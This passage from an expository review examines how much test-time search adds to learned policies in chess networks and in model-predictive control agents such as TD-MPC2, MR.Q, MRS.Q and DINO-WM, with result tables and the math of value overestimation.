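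Each row uses the same networks throughout, so it isolates the effect of search better than a comparison between programs does. Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's raw policy and 566 to Leela's. Leela's raw policy is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's and only 178 points weaker than AlphaZero with search. Better training can replace most of the gain an older network got from search, but the better network still gains nearly as much when search is added.

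The value-only versions also beat the raw policies, by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. The chess value networks evidently rate unlikely moves well enough to avoid the problem that made breadth-first search fail in Sokoban.

The transformer's games involved some search. Its input is only the current position, so it can't carry a plan from one move to the next, and in winning positions it sometimes switched between several winning moves without finishing the game. When its five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to check this and choose among them. This affects only games that are already practically won, so it can't explain how the network reached those positions, but it may have prevented some draws.

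The transformer still needs a lot of computation without search. It evaluates each of about 30 legal moves separately with a network ten times the size of AlphaZero's. Assuming one multiplication per weight for each input token or board square, and no reuse of work between moves, it does about as much arithmetic to choose a move as AlphaZero does with 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues say that their models are too slow to be practical and would do poorly in tournaments with limited computation.

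Leela's developers have since built more efficient networks. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes their transformers designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these are stronger than their own at a similar size and use less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of Leela's transformers, BT4, and describes its policy network as grandmaster level without search. It also reports that the network won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. That opponent was far below grandmaster level, so the match is weak evidence of BT4's strength.

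Both ways of training a searchless chess network still depend on search. BT4 learned from self-play with MCTS, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained another network on labels from Stockfish 17. A searchless network may also do some lookahead internally, since its layers process the position in sequence. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters fixed, puzzle accuracy rose from 55% with two layers to 81% with 16, though it dipped at four and didn't improve further at 32. This is compatible with internal lookahead but doesn't demonstrate it.

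### Where the search went, and which model it used

The word "searchless" covers several different arrangements.

| Agent | Lookahead in training | Lookahead in play | Model used for lookahead | Effect on search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muesli | one step | none | learned | cheaper in training, removed from play |
| Muesli with MCTS added in Go | one step | MCTS | learned | cheaper in training, kept in play |
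| Agents of Oh and colleagues | none | none | none | removed |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | MCTS | none | known rules | moved into training |
| Hex agent with 15 nodes | MCTS, 64 nodes | MCTS, 15 nodes | known rules | partly moved into training, cheaper in play |
| Hex agent with one node | MCTS, 64 nodes | none | known rules | moved into training |
| Leela's policy network | MCTS | none | known rules | moved into training |
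| Chess transformer | Stockfish's search | almost none | known rules | moved into the training labels |

Only the Atari agents come close to doing without search altogether. In board games, the strongest raw policies all learned from a program that used search. That search used the known rules, so it gave them more accurate training targets than a poor learned model could.

The board-game results are also limited as evidence about agents like MuZero, because AlphaZero, Leela and Jones's agents know the rules and so never search an impossible position or predict the wrong result of a move. The benefit they get from a larger search is therefore closer to what MuZero could gain with a perfect model than to what it gains with its learned one. In Go the difference may be small, because MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero as both received more thinking time. In Minipacman, however, larger searches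 in the learned model lowered the score, so more search could not substitute for training at a fixed rate. More training might even improve the model enough to make search more useful instead of replacing it. Repeating Jones's experiment with MuZero agents would show which of these two effects of training is stronger.

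## Control agents with planning switched on and off

Hamrick and colleagues tested three control tasks, and only Acrobot depended heavily on test-time search. Their agents could choose among only five levels for each force, whereas a force in a control task can normally take any value within a range. The agent then has no list of moves to search through, and it usually has to learn how the body responds. Many planning agents for control use model predictive control (MPC) instead of tree search. They plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first one, and then plan again from the new state.

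In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), Wei-Di Chang and colleagues switched MPC on and off in two agents with similar learned models. Planning helped one agent on most tasks and badly hurt the other.

### TD-MPC2 and MR.Q

The first agent, TD-MPC2, learns an encoder, a dynamics function and a reward predictor much like MuZero's. It also learns a policy network $\pi$ and a value function $Q$, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. To rate a sequence of $N$ actions, TD-MPC2 runs the dynamics function forward and computes

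$$V=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^N Q\big(z_N,\pi(z_N)\big)$$

where $r_t$ are the predicted rewards and $z_N$ is the last predicted hidden state. $N$ is only 3, so most of the estimate usually comes from $Q$.

The agent finds good action sequences by repeated sampling. With the settings that Chang and colleagues took from TD-MPC2, the first round has 512 candidates, 24 from the raw policy and the rest random. The agent keeps the 64 with the highest $V$ and averages them, with weights proportional to $\exp(0.5(V-V_{\max}))$. A sequence rated two points below the best one therefore gets 37% of the best one's weight. The random candidates in the next round come from a normal distribution centred on this average. After six rounds, the agent picks one of the best sequences at random, using the same weights, and carries out its first action. Choosing each action takes about 9,000 model predictions.

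MR.Q, the second agent, also learns to predict the next hidden state and the reward, but it never uses these predictions to look ahead. It uses them only to train the features that its policy and value function share, a benefit Muesli also got from its model. MR.Q acts on its raw policy during both training and evaluation.

### The same planner in both agents

Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. The table shows the effect of MPC on the final score in ten of their 17 tasks. Positive numbers mean the agent did better with MPC. The first six tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores run from 0 to 1,000, and the last four from Gym, where they can exceed 10,000. Model error is the mean squared error of the predicted hidden states, in units of $10^{-5}$. Value error is the absolute difference between $V$ and the agent's actual return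 in the simulator.

| Task | MR.Q model error | MR.Q value error | Effect of MPC on MR.Q | TD-MPC2 model error | TD-MPC2 value error | Effect of MPC on TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.04 | 3.0 | −107 | 0.14 | 7.2 | +121 |
| Dog, stand | 8.6 | 15.5 | −238 | 4.4 | 3.7 | −349 |
| Dog, run | 3.5 | 1.1 | −208 | 12.5 | 5.3 | +23 |
| Hopper, hop | 3.8 | 14.1 | −27 | 16.1 | 6.7 | +202 |
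| Humanoid, stand | 5.3 | 4.0 | −757 | 3.4 | 41.2 | +234 |
| Walker, run | 3.0 | 12.5 | −263 | 4.4 | 12.2 | +158 |
| Gym Ant | 4.8 | 136.9 | +166 | 11.5 | 538.9 | −1,901 |
| Gym HalfCheetah | 5.4 | 208.0 | −8,395 | 15.9 | 59.7 | +6,502 |
| Gym Humanoid | 5.2 | 809.3 | −5,693 | 24.4 | 304.5 | −351 |
| Gym Walker2d | 2.5 | 36.6 | −5,870 | 3.3 | 43.6 | −1,963 |

MPC lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of the 17 tasks. Some scores fell sharply, from 6,039 to 169 in Gym Walker2d and from 868 to 111 in Humanoid stand.

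TD-MPC2 did better with MPC on 11 of the 12 DeepMind Control tasks but worse on four of the five Gym tasks. In those four, the episode ends when the body falls over or leaves a safe range. HalfCheetah, the one Gym task where MPC helped, has no such rule, and neither do the DeepMind Control tasks. A planner that fails to predict a fall may lose all later rewards, which could explain this pattern.

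MR.Q's model error was lower than TD-MPC2's on most tasks, and its value error was lower on 11 of 17. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy doesn't determine whether planning with it will help. But they measured both errors on states and actions from the trained agents' own play, while a planner also has to rate sequences that the agent would never carry out. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compared prediction errors on recorded actions with errors on the planner's initial candidates, in agents that plan from images. Models that predict from raw actions made errors several times larger on the candidates. MR.Q's model might therefore be worse than TD-MPC2's on the unfamiliar sequences that a planner has to rate, even though it is as good on familiar ones.

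The effect of MPC on MR.Q also isn't purely a test-time effect, because the MR.Q agents with MPC used it to collect their training data and so ended up with different networks from the agents without it. Switching on MPC only after training would show whether planning chose worse actions than a good policy would have, or kept the agent from learning a good policy.

### Random search on a chain

Chang and colleagues use an example to show that a search can fail even when its model and value function are perfect. An agent stands at the start of a chain of states, with $A$ actions to choose from. One action moves it to the next state, and all the others send it to a state it can't leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain.

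Suppose the agent samples $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions and picks the one with the highest value. Only one of the $A^n$ possible sequences stays on the chain, so the chance that the sample contains it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 random samples, the chance of sampling a particular sequence at least once is 0.63 if it has three actions, 0.01 if it has five and $10^{-7}$ if it has ten. Sampling in several rounds, as TD-MPC2 does, wouldn't help. If every candidate ends at the dead end, they all have a value of zero and the agent can't rank them.

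Looking one step ahead would solve the problem, because 1,000 samples almost certainly include all ten actions and the perfect value function identifies the right one. Looking further ahead only makes the right sequence harder to find.

This calculation applies to unguided search. If a policy network chose the right action 80% of the time, a ten-action sequence would stay on the chain with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and the chance that at least one of 24 such sequences succeeded would be about 93%. MuZero's policy prior makes its search feasible for the same reason. The example supports using short horizons and learned guidance in MPC, but it can't explain why planning hurt MR.Q and helped TD-MPC2, since both agents planned three steps ahead and used their raw policies to suggest candidates.

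### How planning inflates value estimates

Chang and colleagues' explanation builds on Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, who studied how TD-MPC2 learns its values. The value function learns from the target

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. MPC chose the action $a$ in the training data, but the target assumes that the raw policy will choose the next one. Using MPC there as well would be more consistent, but it would take 256 extra searches for every training update.

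Suppose $Q$ overestimates the value of an action. Training moves the raw policy towards actions with high $Q$, so the policy starts to favour this one, and the overestimate enters the target for the previous state. If the true value is 10, the estimate is 15, the reward is 1 and the discount is 0.99, the target becomes 15.9 instead of 10.9. An agent acting on its raw policy would soon try the action, get a lower return than $Q$ predicted, and correct the estimate. An agent acting by MPC may keep finding better actions by planning, in which case it collects no data that would correct the error.

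Lin and colleagues give an example with two starting points. From the first, a planner that looks one step ahead always finds a branch with a reward of 10, so it never visits a state on another branch whose value it overrates. From the second, the planner can't reach that reward, and its uncorrected estimate leads it to a worse outcome.

TD-MPC2's value estimates were higher than the returns its policy earned without planning, and the gap was larger in tasks with more action dimensions. The estimates were 15% too high in a hopping task with four action dimensions and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with hands, which has 61, they were 746% too high in one task and 2,159% too high in another. A larger action space contains more untried actions whose values can be overestimated.

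Planning protects the agent from these errors only a little. In Lin and colleagues' theoretical analysis, planning $H$ steps ahead multiplies the effect of value errors by at most $\gamma^{H-1}$, compared with picking the action with the highest value. With three steps and a discount of 0.99, that factor is 0.98, so the value function matters nearly as much to the planner as to an agent that doesn't plan.

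Chang and colleagues found that adding MPC to MR.Q caused overestimation in nearly every environment. It was lowest in Ant, the only environment where MPC improved the score. TD-MPC2 overestimated less on the whole, but its estimates were still far too high in the five tasks where it did better without MPC.

This correlation doesn't show which caused which. Chang and colleagues compared the value estimates with the returns of the agent using MPC. If planning makes the agent play worse for some other reason, its returns fall, and an unchanged estimate will count as an overestimate. Experiments that change the value function or the raw policy are better evidence because they show whether fixing the estimates makes planning work.

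### Training the raw policy to resemble the planner

One remedy is to keep the raw policy close to the planner, so that the value function only has to rate actions that appear in the training data. Lin and colleagues train the policy by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of actions that the planner produced in the stored data. The first term favours actions with high values, the second keeps the policy varied, and the third, which is new, favours actions that the planner was likely to choose. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. On a set of humanoid tasks it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score, while on seven DeepMind Control tasks the gain was slight. A version that only imitated the planner did almost as well in the two tasks where they tested it.

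Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, also train the raw policy to imitate the planner, much as MuZero trains its raw policy on search results. Their agent, BMPC, uses TD-MPC2's world model design and planner. It stores the planner's action distributions and refreshes a few of them during training, re-planning only about 0.8% as many samples as it trains on.

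Wang and colleagues also ran a true test-time ablation, comparing the raw policy with MPC in the same trained agents. TD-MPC2's raw policy did about as well as MPC when making a simple walker run, but far worse with a humanoid or a dog. BMPC uses the same planner, but its raw policy was nearly as good as its MPC on the 28 DeepMind Control tasks. Because BMPC's raw policy had learned from the planner's results, this is strong evidence that internalisation happens in continuous control too.

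Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that imitating the planner helps by improving the value function. When they added an imitating policy to TD-MPC2 and used it only to suggest candidates to the planner, performance in Dog run and Humanoid run didn't improve. It improved when they also used the policy in the targets for the value function.

Zhan and colleagues (2025) developed BOOM, a third extension of TD-MPC2 that pulls the raw policy towards the planner's actions. Chang and colleagues doubt that this is the best approach, because the planner's choices change much more during training than the raw policy's, so a policy that imitates the planner has to keep adjusting to new targets.

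### Taking the lowest of ten value estimates

Chang and colleagues left the raw policy alone and made the value estimates more pessimistic. Their agent, MRS.Q, adds MPC to MR.Q and trains ten value functions, each with the target

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\min_{i\in\{1,\dots,10\}}Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

It also uses the lowest of the ten estimates at the end of each imagined sequence. MR.Q already used the lower of two estimates in its targets.

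Taking the minimum penalises actions on which the value functions disagree. Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the lowest of two estimates is then $0.56\sigma$ below the true value, and the lowest of ten is $1.54\sigma$ below. Using ten estimates therefore lowers the rating of a familiar action with $\sigma=0.1$ by only 0.15, but lowers that of an unfamiliar action with $\sigma=2$ by 3.1. An overestimate is then much less likely to make the planner choose the unfamiliar action. Real value functions learn from the same data and share some errors, which taking the minimum can't remove.

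The table gives average scores over ten runs, after one million steps. In the Gym column, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches TD3, an older model-free agent. The other columns give scores divided by 1,000. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, with or without hands.

| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
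| MR.Q, no planning | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with MPC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q beats MR.Q with MPC on all four benchmarks, but its advantage over MR.Q without planning is less consistent. Compared with MR.Q without planning, it scores 87% higher on the benchmark with hands and 23% higher on the one without hands. In Gym the difference is small and the confidence intervals overlap, and in DeepMind Control MRS.Q does slightly worse. Adding plain MPC to MR.Q is not always harmful. On the benchmark with hands, it raises the score from 0.31 to 0.38.

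BMPC has the best score in DeepMind Control but does poorly in Gym. It scored 14,319 in HalfCheetah, about the same as MRS.Q, but only 32 in Hopper, where MR.Q scored 2,692. Chang and colleagues had to add a prediction of when the episode ends to adapt BMPC to tasks that can end early, which may explain part of its poor performance in Gym.

They also changed one part of MRS.Q at a time and retrained it. The numbers below are changes in the average score.

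| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two value functions | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Five value functions | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Twenty value functions | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Minimum of two value functions picked at random | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Average instead of minimum during planning | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

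Pessimistic values clearly matter in Gym and for the humanoid with hands, but much less in DeepMind Control. Adding MPC to MR.Q lowered its score there by 0.19, to 0.65, yet MRS.Q with only two value functions would still score about 0.77. Most of the recovery on that benchmark must therefore come from something else. MRS.Q also drops MR.Q's random exploration noise, normalises its hidden states differently, and gives more weight to predicting the next state and the end of an episode. Removing the new normalisation or restoring the noise lowered the DeepMind Control score by no more than 0.04, so none of the single changes that Chang and colleagues tested explains the recovery.

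Using the minimum of ten value functions raised TD-MPC2's score by only 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the benchmark. In Gym, the gain would bring it to about 0.48, still far below MR.Q. Overestimating values is a problem for agents that plan, but it explains only part of the gap between TD-MPC2 and MR.Q.

MRS.Q's results also don't show how much it needs planning once training is over. The ablations retrain the agent with different value functions or other changes, but none tests a trained MRS.Q agent acting on its raw policy, a test Wang and colleagues ran for BMPC. It would also be useful to compare MRS.Q with an MR.Q agent that has ten value functions and no planning. Chang and colleagues timed such an agent but didn't include its scores in their comparison. Training it on HalfCheetah took 16 hours, compared with 10 for ordinary MR.Q and 53 for MRS.Q, so MPC accounts for most of the extra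 training time.

### Planners that search towards a goal image

Some control agents have no raw policy to use when planning is switched off. DINO-WM, which also has no value function, receives a picture of the desired outcome and searches for actions that lead to it. A pretrained image encoder turns the current view and the goal picture into hidden states, and a learned predictor estimates the hidden state that each candidate action sequence would reach. The agent scores each sequence by the distance between that state and the goal's. As in TD-MPC2, the planner samples many sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them. The final plan is the average of the best sequences in the last round.

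Switching off planning would leave such an agent with no way to act, so researchers vary how widely it searches and how often it replans. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, varied both for DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, a later model with the same image encoder and a different predictor. The agent searched either 320 action sequences per plan or the standard 9,000. It either made one plan and carried out all 30 steps without looking again, or replanned every five steps. Each figure is the percentage of 144 episodes in which the agent reached its goal.

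| Task and model | Small search, one plan | Small search, replanning | Standard search, one plan | Standard search, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, JEPA-WM | 61.8 | 89.6 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 56.9 | 82.6 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 12.5 | 36.1 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 16.7 | 41.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 27.1 | 54.9 | 73.6 | 87.5 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 16.0 | 31.9 | 64.6 | 72.9 |

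In PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze, replanning with the small search worked better than one large search, although it rated only 1,920 sequences per episode instead of 9,000. In the block-pushing task Push-T, the large search worked much better. A single plan still did better there when Zhang and Li gave both methods the same total amount of search, succeeding in 70 of 144 episodes compared with 52 for replanning. In the Wall task, where the agent has to get through a door, both a wider search and more frequent planning helped.

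Zhang and Li then ran every sequence from the last round of the search in a simulator to see which ones worked. In PointMaze with JEPA-WM and the small search, at least one sequence reached the goal in 90.3% of episodes, but the sequence that the model rated highest did so in only 56.2%, so the model often rated a failing sequence above one that worked. In Push-T, the search usually didn't find a successful sequence, and the last round contained one in just 26.4% of episodes.

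After the standard search, the top-rated sequence was no more likely to succeed than a random one from the last round (75.7% versus 76.9% in PointMaze). Earlier rounds had already removed most of the bad candidates. The model's ratings helped remove them, so this result doesn't mean that the agent could search without the ratings.

They also replaced the predicted outcome of each sequence with the true one, which is similar to letting MuZero search in the real game. They measured how much worse the top-rated sequence was than the best one, on a scale where 0 is the best choice and 1 is a random one. With true outcomes, this measure fell from 0.61 to 0.06 for JEPA-WM in PointMaze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 in Push-T. Prediction errors caused most of the bad choices in PointMaze. In Push-T, the distance to the goal image ranks sequences poorly even with true outcomes, so a perfect predictor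 would barely help. Two scoring networks that Zhang and Li trained ranked fixed sets of sequences better than this distance did, but neither raised the success rate.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, measured how far they could reduce the search in five newer models that also plan towards a goal. They compared a small budget with the full one on the same starting positions and accepted the small budget once a loss of more than two percentage points looked unlikely enough. If the evidence was unclear, they ran more episodes, and if the budget was too small, they tried the next larger one. They then tested the accepted budget on new episodes. For three of the models, the table shows the accepted budget as a share of the full one and the success rates with both budgets.

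| Model | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 50%: 85 → 88 | 13.3%: 71 → 74 | 80%: 82 → 82 | 30%: 91 → 91 |
| Fast-LeWM | 26.7%: 95 → 89 | 13.3%: 68 → 73 | 80%: 82 → 81 | 50%: 94 → 94 |
| INTACT | 26.7%: 95 → 94 | 3.3%: 98 → 100 | 3.3%: 85 → 100 | 3.3%: 100 → 100 |

Over 16 combinations of model and task, the accepted budget averaged 30% of the full one, and in 14 of them its success rate was within two percentage points of the full budget's. Each test had 100 episodes, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Li and colleagues tried only certain sizes and stopped at the first that passed, so the accepted budgets are not the smallest that would work.

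INTACT needed one round of search instead of 30 in three of the four tasks. It has a network that suggests actions, much like a raw policy. LeWM and Fast-LeWM search without such a network, and they needed between 13% and 80% of their full budgets on the same tasks. In Reacher, where INTACT moves a simulated arm to a target, the 29 additional rounds lowered its success rate from 100% to 85%. INTACT can also act on its network's suggestions without searching, so researchers could test whether it needs any search at all.
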